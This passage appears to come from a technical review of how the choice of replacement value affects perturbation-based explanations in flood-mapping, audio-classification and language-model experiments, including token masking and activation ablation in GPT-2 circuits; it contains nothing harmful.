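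In Clusters I, III and IV, turning a patch of water into background made the network *more* confident about the remaining water. For Cluster I, Schlegel and Hänsch suggest that the replaced patches contained bright or rough spots, which had counted as evidence against water. Flooded vegetation could produce such spots through the double bounce that Bonafilia and colleagues describe. For Cluster II, Schlegel and Hänsch suggest that the replaced patches were clean, dark water that had helped the network.

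Their explanation for the other clusters is harder to follow. They say that replacing the water's edge can make the transition between classes clearer in Cluster V and can remove useful cues in Clusters III and IV. The first effect should make the network more confident, giving a negative score, and the second should give a positive score. The average water scores in these clusters have the opposite signs. The edge may behave differently from the rest of the water, but the tiny spots in Cluster V contain little water besides the edge.

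The clusters are also partly defined by the class-mean scores, so it isn't surprising that those scores differ between them. The changes of sign between images are real, but the clusters don't show what causes them. The amount of water alone doesn't explain them, because the sign of the water score switches back and forth as coverage falls from Cluster I to Cluster V. A better test would group the images only by the three properties of the water, then check whether the groups predict the sign.

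### Patch size and shape

Schlegel and Hänsch compared square patches 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide, or about 80 metres, 320 metres and 1.3 kilometres on the ground. They placed the squares side by side or overlapping by half, and also tried superpixels of matching size. All these maps used the class mean.

Larger patches received larger scores, because replacing more of the image changes the output more. Each of the largest squares covers 1/16 of the image, while each of the smallest covers 1/4,096. The same score therefore means different things at different patch sizes. Squares and superpixels of similar size had scores in the same range.

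A large patch can also combine opposite effects. Suppose a stretch of river would score 0.03 on its own and the bank beside it would score −0.02. If the effects add up, a patch that covers both scores 0.01, and the map shows mild support across the whole patch. The user can't tell that the bank counted against the prediction.

Smaller patches separate the river from the bank, but they can fail when a class fills much of the scene, as Klotz and colleagues describe for farmland. Hiding one small patch leaves plenty of evidence for the class, so every patch may get a score near zero even though the network relies on the class as a whole. Smaller patches also take longer. Without overlap, an image needs 16 runs of the network with the largest patches and 4,096 with the smallest, and overlapping the patches by half roughly quadruples the number.

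Schlegel and Hänsch found that superpixels followed rivers and shorelines best. But superpixels get their boundaries from the image, so the map will tend to follow a riverbank even if the riverbank doesn't affect the network's prediction. That match makes the map easier to read, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness. Schlegel and Hänsch ran the deletion test only with 32-pixel squares, so it can't show which size or shape gives the most faithful map.

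The outline of a superpixel may also reveal what was removed. Blücher and colleagues found that networks could still recognise more of the original class in photographs when the regions filled with simple substrates followed the outlines of objects. In a radar image, a river-shaped strip filled with the channel minimum would still look much like a river.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, also found that the division into regions matters. Starting from RISE, they varied several parts of the procedure and scored the resulting explanations. The segmentation method and the choice between scoring pixels and scoring whole segments both had significant effects, but the formula for calculating the attributions had little effect. Region shape had only a small effect on the R-OMS score of Blücher and colleagues, but this doesn't contradict the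 finding, because that score doesn't involve an explanation.

The effect of a substrate can also depend on the size of the regions. Blücher and colleagues found that simple substrates, such as the dataset mean, left the original class easier to recognise when the regions were large. Inpainting and diffusion filling worked better with small regions, where there was less to reconstruct at a time.

Schlegel and Hänsch couldn't detect this kind of interaction, because they compared sizes using only the class mean and compared substrates using only 32-pixel squares. The maps they compare cover 13 of the 45 possible combinations of five substrates, three sizes and three ways of dividing the image. The missing combinations probably matter for shuffling, because shuffling an 8-pixel square leaves the course of a wide river intact, while shuffling a 128-pixel square can destroy it.

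### A deletion test without a neutral value

To test whether the maps were faithful, Schlegel and Hänsch deleted patches in order of relevance and tracked how well the network found the water. They first tried replacing the patches with Gaussian noise. The network consistently classified the noisy regions as water, whatever had been there before, and didn't reliably detect the real water.

Noise therefore couldn't represent missing information. The network has only two classes, water and background, and their probabilities must add up to 1, so its output can't indicate that neither is present. Replacing a patch of lake with noise could leave it classified as water, which would make an important patch look unimportant.

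They switched to a substrate that depends on each pixel's class. Water pixels get the average value of the background in the same image, and background pixels get the average value of the water. Each deletion is meant to make the network choose the wrong class. This solves the problem with noise, but the test now measures the effect of inserting evidence for the other class.

At each step, they measured the remaining overlap with the reference labels by a Dice score:

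Dice = (2I + 1) / (P + W + 1)

All three quantities are computed inside the area the network originally predicted to be water. P is the sum of the predicted water values there, excluding clouds, and W is the number of pixels the labels mark as water. I is the sum of the predicted values at those labelled pixels. The score is 1 for perfect agreement. Excluding images with heavy cloud, where the optical labels are less useful, left 44 test images, about nine per cluster.

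| Substrate in the explanation | Cluster I | Cluster II | Cluster III | Cluster IV | Cluster V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel minimum | Area typically above 0.7 | Area typically above 0.7 | Area typically above 0.7 | Area typically above 0.7 | Area typically above 0.7 |
| Class mean | Area about 0.6 to 0.7 | Dice falls to about 0.3 in the first 30% | Area about 0.6 to 0.7 | Area about 0.6 to 0.7 | Dice falls to a similar level in the first 10% |
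| Shuffled pixels | Area near 0.7 | Area near 0.7 | Area near 0.3 | Area near 0.3 | Area near 0.3 |

The areas are measured under the Dice curve, and a map scores better if the curve falls early. The local constant and the patch from another image gave curves similar to those for the class mean. No substrate did well in every cluster. The class mean did better than shuffling in Cluster II but worse in Clusters III and IV.

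Schlegel and Hänsch expect a faithful map to give a medium area, so neither a smaller nor a larger area is always better. They reason that the score may recover once the test starts deleting patches that disturbed the prediction. With the class mean, they saw this recovery in Cluster V but not in Cluster II, where the score stayed low after the early fall.

### Why the test favours maps that rank water first

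The timing of the drops suggests that the Dice score falls mainly when the test starts deleting the water. Maps made with the channel minimum rank the background first. Their scores stay near 0.8, then drop after about 60 per cent of the deletions in Cluster I, 70 per cent in Cluster II, and 85 to 95 per cent in Clusters III and IV. The drop comes later in images with less water.

This is likely because the score counts only the pixels that the network originally predicted as water. Replacing background with water-like values may make the network predict water there, but this affects the score only if it also changes the prediction at the counted pixels. Replacing water with background overwrites counted pixels directly.

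The relevance score, by contrast, leaves out the replaced pixels, which can make a correct score look wrong. In an invented example, an image has 100 water pixels, and the network gives each a water probability of 0.90. Replacing a patch that contains 20 of them lowers their probability to 0.05 and raises that of the other 80 to 0.95. The patch's relevance is 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05, which correctly shows that the patch lowered the water probability elsewhere. But replacing it also lowers the Dice score from 0.95 to 0.87, because the 20 replaced pixels now count as missed water. The map would therefore score worse on the test for ranking this patch low.

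Schlegel and Hänsch conclude that maps which rank water above background better match how the network reaches its prediction. That may be true, but such maps would tend to score well on the test anyway. A useful control would rank the water patches first, in random order, without using the network's response to any perturbation. If it scored as well as the best maps, the test would measure little more than whether a map ranks water first.

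Schlegel and Hänsch raise a related doubt about their results for shuffling. In Clusters III to V, the water is so fragmented that most patches containing water also contain a shoreline. Shuffling such a patch breaks up the shoreline, the patch gets a high score, and deleting the patch removes water. The map therefore passes the test even if the network was reacting to the broken shoreline and not to the loss of water. For this reason, they say the apparent faithfulness of these maps may be a coincidence.

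### Does the test favour maps made with the class mean?

Over water, the class-mean explanation and the deletion test insert nearly the same thing, since both use the average background value. Over background, the explanation inserts background but the test inserts water. Their replacements therefore match only partly, and Blücher and colleagues found that Shapley values usually scored best when the two matched fully.

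The class mean did poorly in Clusters I, III and IV, where its maps ranked the background above water, so any advantage from the match wasn't enough to make it do best in every cluster. Its success in Clusters II and V could come from the match, from ranking water first, or from its maps being more faithful to the network in those images.

Repeating the deletion test with other substrates could help separate these explanations. For example, the test could replace water with real background from other images and background with real water. If the class-mean maps then performed worse relative to the other maps, the match had probably helped them. Measuring the advantage of putting water first would still require the control ranking.

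### Testing other networks and other floods

The contradictory signs in Cluster II are strong evidence that the substrate can reverse an explanation of this U-Net, but they don't show how often this would happen with other networks or data. Schlegel and Hänsch treat the channel minimum and shuffling as more stable across scenes than the other three substrates, but even this grouping could depend on what their U-Net learned. They recommend justifying the substrate for each use and considering it when interpreting a map, but they don't name one as the most faithful.

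Other researchers have trained models that could be used to repeat the experiment. *Explainable Flood Segmentation on Sentinel-1 SAR1 Imagery Using CNN and Transformer Architectures* (2026) uses the same hand-labelled images with both kinds of network, but separates permanent water from flooded land, making three classes. Repeating the experiment with these models would help to show whether the results depend on having only two classes, although the third still isn't a neutral answer. The test set is small, with only 27 images containing flooded pixels.

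*GEOID-Flood* (2026) covers 219 floods in 65 countries, enough to identify clusters in one set of floods and check them in another. It also includes radar images from before each flood, which could serve as a substrate with a clear physical meaning. Replacing a flooded patch with the same ground before the flood would show how the prediction would change if that patch had stayed dry. The inserted patch would still be evidence for background, but the user would know exactly what was being compared.

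## Audio classification: filling gaps in a spectrogram

The flood-detection network had only two classes, so its output couldn't indicate that a patch was neither water nor ground. A network trained on AudioSet, a large collection of ten-second YouTube clips, gives each of 527 classes a separate probability, so in principle all of them could be low. But the classes include "Silence", "White noise", "Static" and "Mains hum", so the usual substrates are sounds the network has learned to recognise.

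Most of these networks take a *spectrogram* as input, which is a picture of sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. In *PANNs*, Kong, Cao and colleagues (2019) make spectrograms for a family of convolutional networks by measuring the strength of each frequency in overlapping 32-millisecond windows, 100 times a second. They group the frequencies into 64 bands on the mel scale, which is based on human hearing, and take the logarithm of the energy in each band. A ten-second clip becomes a picture of 1,001 by 64 values.

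Taking the logarithm turns silence, which has zero energy, into a very low number, so a zero written into the finished spectrogram stands for something louder than silence. In *SpecAugment*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2019) normalise their spectrograms to an average of zero, so a zero there means average energy. Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, warn that filling with zeros can make quiet passages louder.

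### What a fully masked clip sounds like

In September 2026, García-Peguinho and colleagues tested three substrates on 1,100 AudioSet clips from 22 classes. They replaced regions before the mel and logarithm steps, in the complex spectrogram, where each entry has a magnitude and a phase:

- Zero sets the entry to 0, which is true silence.
- The mean fill uses the clip's average magnitude at that frequency and keeps the original phase.
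- The noise fill also keeps the phase, but its magnitude is the absolute value of a random number. The number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation equal to the clip's average magnitude at that frequency.

The mean and noise fills have the same expected energy at each frequency. One is steady and the other fluctuates.

Two of the three classifiers are PANNs networks, identical except that only one was trained with SpecAugment, which hides random stretches of time and bands of frequency in the training spectrograms. The third is an Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST; Gong, Chung and Glass, 2021), also trained with SpecAugment. The table shows which class most often ranked first when the substrate replaced the *whole* clip, that class's average probability, and the number of clips for which it ranked first.

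| Classifier | Zero | Mean | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST, with SpecAugment | Silence (0.61; all 1,100) | Mains hum (0.69; 857) | White noise (0.47; 969) |
| PANNs, without SpecAugment | Silence (0.33; all 1,100) | Buzzer (0.22; 273) | White noise (0.34; 618) |
| PANNs, with SpecAugment | Music (0.19; all 1,100) | Sine wave (0.51; 295) | Static (0.23; 348) |

Most of these labels accurately describe the substrate. Holding a clip's average spectrum steady for ten seconds produces a hum or a tone, and two of the three networks label an owl's hoot treated this way as a "sine wave".

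García-Peguinho and colleagues conclude that none of the substrates is free of information. By their standard, an information-free substrate would produce a probability of 0.5 for every class, which they say no substrate can guarantee. This standard is odd, because those probabilities would imply about 264 sounds in every clip. A network given no information should assign each class a probability roughly equal to its frequency in training. "Music" is one of the most common AudioSet labels, so a weak "Music" prediction from the PANNs network trained with SpecAugment may be fairly close to no answer.

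### Splitting the change in output

Explanations usually hide only part of a clip. García-Peguinho and colleagues made 9,600 partial masks per clip, most of which kept about half of it, and compared the outputs for all 527 classes at once. They turned each probability q into a logit, ln(q/(1 − q)), so that every output is a point in a space with 527 dimensions. Let v₀ be the output for the fully masked clip, v₁ the output for the original and v the output for a partly masked one. With d = v₁ − v₀ and Δ = v − v₀,

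τ = (Δ · d) / ‖d‖²

d⊥ = ‖Δ − τd‖

τ is how far the output has moved along the straight line from fully masked to original, and d⊥ is its distance from that line. The *off-axis share* is d⊥/‖Δ‖. It averaged 0.41 to 0.53 for the AST, depending on the substrate, and 0.67 to 0.77 for the two PANNs networks.

Even a perfectly neutral substrate could produce shares this high. In an invented example, a clip contains a dog barking in the rain. The original clip's logits for "dog" and "rain" are 4 and 3 higher than those of the fully masked clip. A mask that hides only the rain gives Δ = (4, 0) and d = (4, 3), so τ = 0.64, d⊥ = 2.4 and the off-axis share is 0.6. The output leaves the line because the mask removes one sound and keeps the other. An explanation of "dog" would still be correct, since it uses only the logit for "dog".

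The shares also have to be squared before they add to 1. In the example, the part along the line is 0.8 of the total length and the other part is 0.6, and their squares are 0.64 and 0.36. Shares of 0.41 and 0.77 correspond to about 17 and 59 per cent of the squared distance.

The size of the share is therefore weak evidence against the substrates. Comparisons between substrates on the same masks are more useful, and one result for the AST is hard to explain unless the substrate itself affected the score. When noise replaced less than a quarter of the clip, the score for the correct class was on average higher than for the intact clip. The 22 classes include rain, frying food and hair dryers, which sound a lot like noise, so the AST may have treated the noise as evidence for the correct class.

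García-Peguinho and colleagues also expect this to affect some attribution methods more than others. LIME gives the most weight to lightly masked clips, where the AST's off-axis distance is smallest. KernelSHAP gives the least weight to half-masked clips, where the distance is largest for the PANNs networks. They computed no explanations, so they have not tested this prediction.

### The same network with and without masked training

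The two PANNs networks had the same training data, so comparing them isolates the effect of SpecAugment. When the whole clip was masked with zeros, SpecAugment reduced the probability of "Silence" from 0.33 to 0.04. Under partial masking with zeros, it greatly reduced the off-axis distance when little of the clip remained. The typical variation in that distance from mask to mask fell from 14.6 to 7.5. Results for the mean and noise fills changed very little under partial masking, so SpecAugment didn't simply make all the outputs weaker.

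Training with SpecAugment also changed which fill provoked the weakest response under full masking. The probability in the table was lowest for the mean fill without SpecAugment (0.22) and for the zero fill with it (0.19). With SpecAugment, the mean fill had the highest probability (0.51). This comparison is crude because the top class for the mean fill covers only about a quarter of the clips. SpecAugment did not make any fill harmless under partial masking, as the off-axis share stayed at 0.67 or above for both networks. There is only one network of each kind, so some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

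García-Peguinho and colleagues suggest that the network learned to ignore zero-filled regions. But SpecAugment sets values to zero in the log-mel spectrogram, where zero doesn't mean silence, while their own zero fill removes the energy before the logarithm is taken. If they are right about the cause, the network must have learned something more general, perhaps to ignore any flat block.

The explanation study also hid more of the spectrogram than was usual in training, typically half. Gong and colleagues trained their AST with masks covering up to 192 of about 1,000 time steps and up to 48 of 128 frequency bands. At their largest, a time mask and a frequency mask together hide about half the spectrogram, but most pairs hide much less.

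SpecAugment made the disturbance caused by silence smaller but harder to correct. Without it, the off-axis changes were concentrated in about 8 effective dimensions, and a single direction accounted for 32 per cent of their variance. That direction hardly depended on how much of the clip was masked, so one could try to estimate and subtract it. With SpecAugment, the changes spread over about 18 dimensions and the main direction was less stable.

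### Whether the explanations change

Mishra and colleagues had already shown that the substrate changes explanations of a network that detects singing. They divided excerpts of about 1.6 seconds into ten segments and used a version of LIME to find the three most influential. In seven of eight excerpts, no segment ranked in the top three under every one of the five substrates. They then built 656 test excerpts, each with three segments of singing inserted into instrumental music, and counted how often the explanations included those segments.

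| Substrate | All three found | At least two found |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the excerpt | 34% | 84% |
| Zero | 24% | 81% |
| Noise | 18% | 80% |
| Lowest value in the excerpt | 7% | 63% |
| Random choice, for comparison | 1% | 18% |

Because the network's inputs are normalised, zero is probably close to average energy, not nearly silent as Mishra and colleagues describe it. That would explain why zero and the excerpt's average gave the most similar explanations. The lowest value, which is the closest of the four to silence, did worst.

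In *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021) did not find this effect for a similar singing detector, where filling gaps with zero, the minimum or the mean gave similar results. They also found a more basic problem with LIME. When they altered clips just enough to change the network's answer, then kept the alteration only in the three segments LIME ranked highest, the answer changed in just 21 to 53 per cent of cases.

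*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) compared silence and noise as replacements for parts of recordings with known event times. The researchers cut each recording into 100-millisecond segments and replaced 20 to 40 per cent of it with either true silence (zeros in the sound wave) or Gaussian noise of varying loudness. As in LIME, they fitted a simpler model to about 3,000 altered versions of each recording and used its importance scores as the explanation.

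A segment counts as inside the event if it overlaps the event by more than 90 milliseconds, and as outside if it doesn't overlap at all. The benchmark ignores segments with a smaller overlap. The score is the probability that a random segment from inside the event ranks above a random one from outside, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The event may be longer than the part the network uses, as with a planted pattern in a synthetic time series.

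Filling the gaps with silence worked better for finding speech, music and dogs in AudioSet clips, where the network was an AST. Filling them with noise worked better for finding kick drums in synthetic drum sequences, where a different network counted the kicks. Drum hits fade quickly, so the labelled times include near-silence that the network probably doesn't use. Scoring only the start of each hit raised the best score to nearly 1 but left the ranking unchanged. For a third network, which detected the word "little" in speech, every combination scored nearly 1.

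Bolaños and colleagues suspect that the best substrate depends on the network. Their comparison can't establish this, because the drum task also differed in its sounds and its question, and each task had only 44 to 71 recordings. A deletion-style faithfulness test wouldn't have settled it either, because on the drums SHAP ranked first by that test and last by the event times.

Silence worked poorly for the singing detector, whose training included altered pitch, speed and filtering but no masks, and well for the AST, whose standard training includes masks. This fits the PANNs comparison, though the two networks differ in many other ways. The AST result also shows that a substrate doesn't have to be neutral to be useful. In the study by García-Peguinho and colleagues, an AST labelled silence as "Silence" with probability 0.61, yet silence was the better substrate for locating a dog, perhaps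 because evidence for "Silence" does little harm to an explanation of "Dog".

### Removing instruments instead of rectangles

Sounds in a recording mix instead of hiding each other like objects in a photograph, so a rectangle cut from a spectrogram usually removes parts of several sounds at once. *audioLIME* (2020) uses source separation software to split a recording into sources such as vocals, bass and drums. It then switches off whole sources and mixes the rest, so the altered recording still sounds like music. Four to six sources give only 16 to 64 combinations, so the network can process all of them.

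Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020), in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, tested the method on a network they had deliberately trained badly. They trained it to tell guitar from piano on recordings in which the guitar always came with drums and the piano never did. It was 99.9 per cent accurate on recordings that followed this pattern and 12.6 per cent accurate on recordings that reversed it. When the network predicted "guitar" on the reversed recordings, the method ranked the drums as the most important source more than 99 per cent of the time.

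The test favoured the method because the true cause was one of the sources it could switch off. Half the training recordings had no drums, so removing the drums gave the network a kind of input it had seen in training. With real recordings, the separation can leave traces of one source in another. Haunschmid and colleagues left dividing the sources by time for later work, so the method identified which instrument mattered but not when.

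Later work hasn't consistently adopted this approach. *What Did the MLLM Hear?* (2026), which explains the words produced by audio language models, still sets whole frequency bands to zero in the complex spectrogram and turns the result back into sound. Its scores count only falls in a word's probability, so a band scores zero if silencing it makes the word more likely.

Another approach is to fill the gaps with a value the network saw in training. In *SPES*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2024) explain speech transcription and translation by setting patches of the spectrogram to zero, which is the recording's average energy after normalisation. They chose zero because SpecAugment had used the same value when the network was trained.

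That reasoning depends on the network's training recipe, so it doesn't apply to every network trained on the same recordings. *SpecAugment* is optional, as the PANNs pair shows, and developers can fill the masks differently. *Full-Frequency Temporal Patching and Structured Masking for Enhanced Audio Classification* (2025) trains an AST on AudioSet with a new kind of mask, filled with the mean of the spectrogram. For a network trained that way, average energy would be a familiar fill and silence might not be, even though the training recordings were the same.

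## Language models: replacing tokens and internal activations

Training an audio network on spectrograms with hidden parts can make it familiar with the fill used to hide them. BERT, a text model from 2018, similarly became familiar with a special mask token, which replaced some words during its original training. BERT had to predict those words, so for BERT the token marks a word to predict, which is different from having no word there.

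Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and convert each one into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. A mechanism called *attention* then combines information from different tokens. Someone who wants to remove a word can change the tokens, the embeddings or the attention.

| Substrate | What the model receives | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the word is deleted) | A shorter text | Later words move up, and "not good" can become "good" |
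| Mask token | A marker for a missing word | Shows that a word belongs here; many newer models have no such token |
| Padding token | Filler that normally makes texts equally long | Models usually ignore padding, so its embedding may have no learned meaning |
| Zero embedding | A list of zeros in the word's position | No ordinary token looks like this |
| Another word | An ordinary text | Can bring in evidence for a different answer |
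| Blocked attention | The other words, with no access to this one | Leaves a gap in the numbering of positions |

Recent papers still use different perturbations. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces words in a question with the padding token. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention rather than deleting tokens, because deletion would change the positions of the other tokens and require tokenizing the text again. *XU-RS* (2026) sets a token's embedding to zero and compares the effect with the average for 20 randomly chosen tokens. This control subtracts the general effect of zeroing an embedding, but not effects that depend on which token is zeroed.

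### Explanations that depend on the random seed

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that when features are replaced in the input to a single trained model, the replacement is clearly what changed the prediction. They therefore consider the usual objection to out-of-distribution inputs, that the cause of a changed output is unclear, too weak. Their own objection concerns where the model's response to the replacement comes from.

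They imagine training BERT further to label single words as positive or negative. A masking explanation compares the model's score for the word with its score for the mask token alone. The mask token never appears in the new training data, so its score depends largely on things like the random starting weights.

Suppose two models trained on the same data assign the same score to every word in it, including a 0.8 probability that "fine" is positive. The first model gives the mask token 0.9, so masking "fine" raises the score by 0.1 and the word appears to count against a positive label. The second gives the mask token 0.2, so masking "fine" lowers the score by 0.6 and the word appears to strongly support a positive label.

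People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data, not its random seed. Hase and colleagues call explanations that break this expectation *socially misaligned*, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg. To address the problem, Hase and colleagues propose *Counterfactual Training*, which adds a second copy of each text to the training batch, with the same label but only 5 to 50 per cent of its tokens left in place. The model then learns from data how to respond to missing words.

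To compare substrates, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, on two datasets: SNLI (pairs of sentences) and SST-2 (sentiment). They removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and measured accuracy, assuming that a smaller drop meant a less unfamiliar input. Accuracy fell least with blocked attention and the mask token. The largest gap between the better of these two and the third-placed substrate ranged from 1.61 to 5.48 points, depending on the model and dataset. For BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero embeddings than with the mask token.

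Averaging the model's predictions over plausible replacement words from a generative model often gave the worst results, regularly more than 10 points behind the best substrate. This is odd if accuracy measures familiarity, because generated words should give the most natural text. A likely reason is that the generator isn't given the label, so it may turn a "dreadful" film into a "wonderful" one, which lowers accuracy by adding evidence for the wrong label.

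Counterfactual Training improved accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points, but lowered accuracy on ordinary test texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. It also nearly removed the differences in accuracy between substrates, although blocked attention still beat zero embeddings by 2.23 points when 80 per cent of the tokens were missing. This comparison used only BERT on SNLI, with a separate model trained for each substrate. It shows that training can make several substrates familiar to a model, but it doesn't show that those substrates then produce the same explanations.

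Counterfactual Training also changed the ranking of explanation methods. On SNLI, Hase and colleagues measured how much BERT's confidence fell when only the top-ranked tokens remained, so lower scores are better. With ordinary training, LIME scored 20.0 and Anchors, a method that looks for a set of words sufficient to preserve the prediction, scored 11.9. With Counterfactual Training, LIME did better than Anchors, scoring 27.1 to its 31.0. The two kinds of training produce different models, so part of this reversal could reflect a real change in how well each method works. For the same reason, Counterfactual Training can explain only the new model it produces, not one that is already in use.

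### Choosing the substrate that changes performance least

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) used the comparison of substrates as a rule for choosing them in models that read documents. One such model, LayoutLMv3, takes in the words on a page, their order, their coordinates and an image of the page, and each kind of input needs its own substrate. The candidates were the mask token, the padding token and zero embeddings for the token-based inputs, and a mean or random image for the page image.

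They tried the candidates in every combination, replacing a random 10, 25, 40 or 80 per cent of the feature groups, which are whole words or patches of the picture. They repeated each test with three random seeds. The sensitivity to substrate b at replacement level α is

sensitivity(b, α) = f(b, α) − f₀

Here f₀ is the model's performance on unaltered documents, and f(b, α) is its average performance over all combinations that include b. The rule averages the sensitivity over the four levels and picks the substrate with the smallest loss.

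They illustrate the rule with LayoutLMv3 on two datasets. Before any replacement, the model identified document types in RVL-CDIP with 94.12 per cent accuracy and labelled the words on forms in FUNSD with an F1 score of 88.09. Replacing words with the mask token, spatial positions with zero embeddings and the picture with the mean image reduced its performance least. The differences between replacement methods grew as more of the document was replaced.

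The rule is based on the reasoning that every candidate removes information, so a larger loss probably comes from unfamiliar inputs. This works only if the candidates remove the same amount of information. A "substrate" that put every original word back would have a sensitivity of exactly zero, so the rule would select it. Replacing words with synonyms would probably also give a sensitivity close to zero.

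A stricter version of the rule avoids this problem. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, study replacements inside a network, but their argument also applies to inputs. They separate two effects of a replacement, *deletion* (the removal of the original information) and *spoofing* (the insertion of misleading information). To isolate deletion, they find the replacement that minimizes the model's loss, considering only replacements that don't depend on the input.

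Let g(s) be the average loss when every input gets the same replacement s. Drawing s at random, independently of the input, gives an expected loss that is an average of g(s), which can't be lower than the smallest g(s). Some constant is therefore at least as good as any random replacement, and any loss above that constant's must come from spoofing. The proof doesn't apply to synonyms or generated text, because they depend on the input.

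The mask token, the padding token and zero embeddings are the same for every document, so they meet this condition. The mean image does too if it is averaged over the dataset rather than the page itself. The rule is more defensible for these candidates than its stated reasoning suggests, but it would fail if synonyms were added.

Even a constant substrate can score well just by pushing the model towards the most common class. Suppose a collection has 90 invoices and 10 letters. A substrate that makes the model predict "invoice" keeps accuracy at 90 per cent even when it replaces the whole document, while one that makes the model choose between the two classes at random gives about 50 per cent. The rule picks the first substrate, and an explanation made with it would give no importance to any word in an invoice, because the model predicts "invoice" without them. The same default-class problem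 occurred with the synthetic time series, and a balanced dataset would reduce it.

Saifullah and colleagues used the same substrates to produce explanations and to test them. A match of this kind gave Shapley values an advantage in the image experiments of Blücher and colleagues. Occlusion ranked as the most faithful of 13 methods across eight datasets and four models. The shared substrate can't fully explain that ranking, because raw attention, which needs no substrate, also ranked in the top four for faithfulness, while LIME and KernelSHAP, which share the test's substrate, did not. Repeating the tests with the rejected substrates would show how much the match contributed.

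### Replacing part of the model itself

Researchers also replace values inside language models. Each layer of a transformer contains *attention heads*, which move information between tokens, and a block called an MLP, which processes each token separately. The numbers these components produce for a prompt are their *activations*. To find out what a component contributes, researchers can *ablate* it, which means replacing its activations while the model runs. They also use ablation to test a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections thought to perform a task. They ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the model can still do the task.

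A popular task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The answer is Mary, the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI).

Suppose a head outputs two numbers. The first is 10 for every sentence in the task and indicates that a name comes next. The second is 2 if the answer is Mary and −2 if it is John, and each name is the answer in half the sentences.

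| Ablation | Replacement | Head's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (10, 2) | Mary |
| Zero | Zeros | (0, 0) | Perhaps not a name at all |
| Mean | Average over the task's sentences | (10, 0) | A name, but no preference between the two |
| Resampled | Value from a random sentence in the task | (10, 2) or (10, −2) | Mary or John, equally often |
| Counterfactual | Value from the same sentence with the names' roles swapped | (10, −2) | John |

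Zero ablation tests everything the head does, while the others test only its part in choosing between the names. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes this by splitting a head's output into its mean and its deviation from the mean. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. (Many researchers also use "resample ablation" for the last row of the table.)

### Early comparisons in GPT-2

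Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt when searching for important components inside a model. They used *activation patching*, which runs the model three times. The first run uses a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt. The third repeats the corrupted prompt but restores the clean activations of one component. If the model then predicts "Paris" again, that component probably matters.

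The experiments corrupted the key words in a prompt either by adding strong Gaussian noise to their embeddings or by swapping in similar words, such as "The Colosseum". The tests of factual recall used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts, and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which would suggest that the model processes the fact there, but swapped words produced no obvious peak. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

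In results averaged over 500 prompts, the two corruptions also picked out different heads for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. When heads were scored by the probability of the right name, swapping detected one of the three "name mover" heads, which copy the answer to the output, and noise detected none. Noise detected one of two heads that respond to repeated names, and swapping missed that head.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal operation. On clean prompts, the name movers give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Under noise, they split it almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that normally guide the name movers fully recovered the model's preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words where possible, though they note that noise doesn't always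 exaggerate the peaks, since swapping gave sharper ones in some arithmetic tasks.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the best-known IOI circuit, which other researchers found by hand. A circuit's score is the share of the full model's preference for the correct name that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. The original study used mean ablation and reported 87 per cent. Replacing whole components with resampled activations gave systematically lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating the connections between components instead gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100 per cent in the version closest to the original hypothesis. Other combinations gave scores below zero. The seven earlier studies the paper reviewed each used a different procedure.

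They also examined a tiny transformer whose program they knew exactly. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The model uses one connection only for information about position, which is the same for every text. Resampling therefore leaves this information unchanged, and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the information, so the connection seems essential.

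An earlier study defined the true circuit as the connections needed under zero ablation, and three search algorithms that use resampling failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit using resampling and made all three algorithms ablate connections, each recovered it perfectly. As in the two-feature model, the explanation depends on the choice of replacement even when we know exactly how the model works.

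Li and Janson used the IOI task in GPT-2 small to estimate how much of a measured effect comes from the replacement. For each component, they searched for the constant that did the least damage when substituted, a method they call *optimal ablation*. For the median component, the loss with this constant was 11.1 per cent of the loss with zero, 17.7 per cent of that with resampling and 33.0 per cent of that with the mean. By their definition, most of the apparent importance under those three ablations was spoofing, an effect of the replacement itself. Optimal ablation also ranked components much as counterfactual ablation did, with a correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 between zero and counterfactual ablation. Agreement between two replacement methods doesn't prove that either ranking is right, however.

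### Benchmarks and recent results

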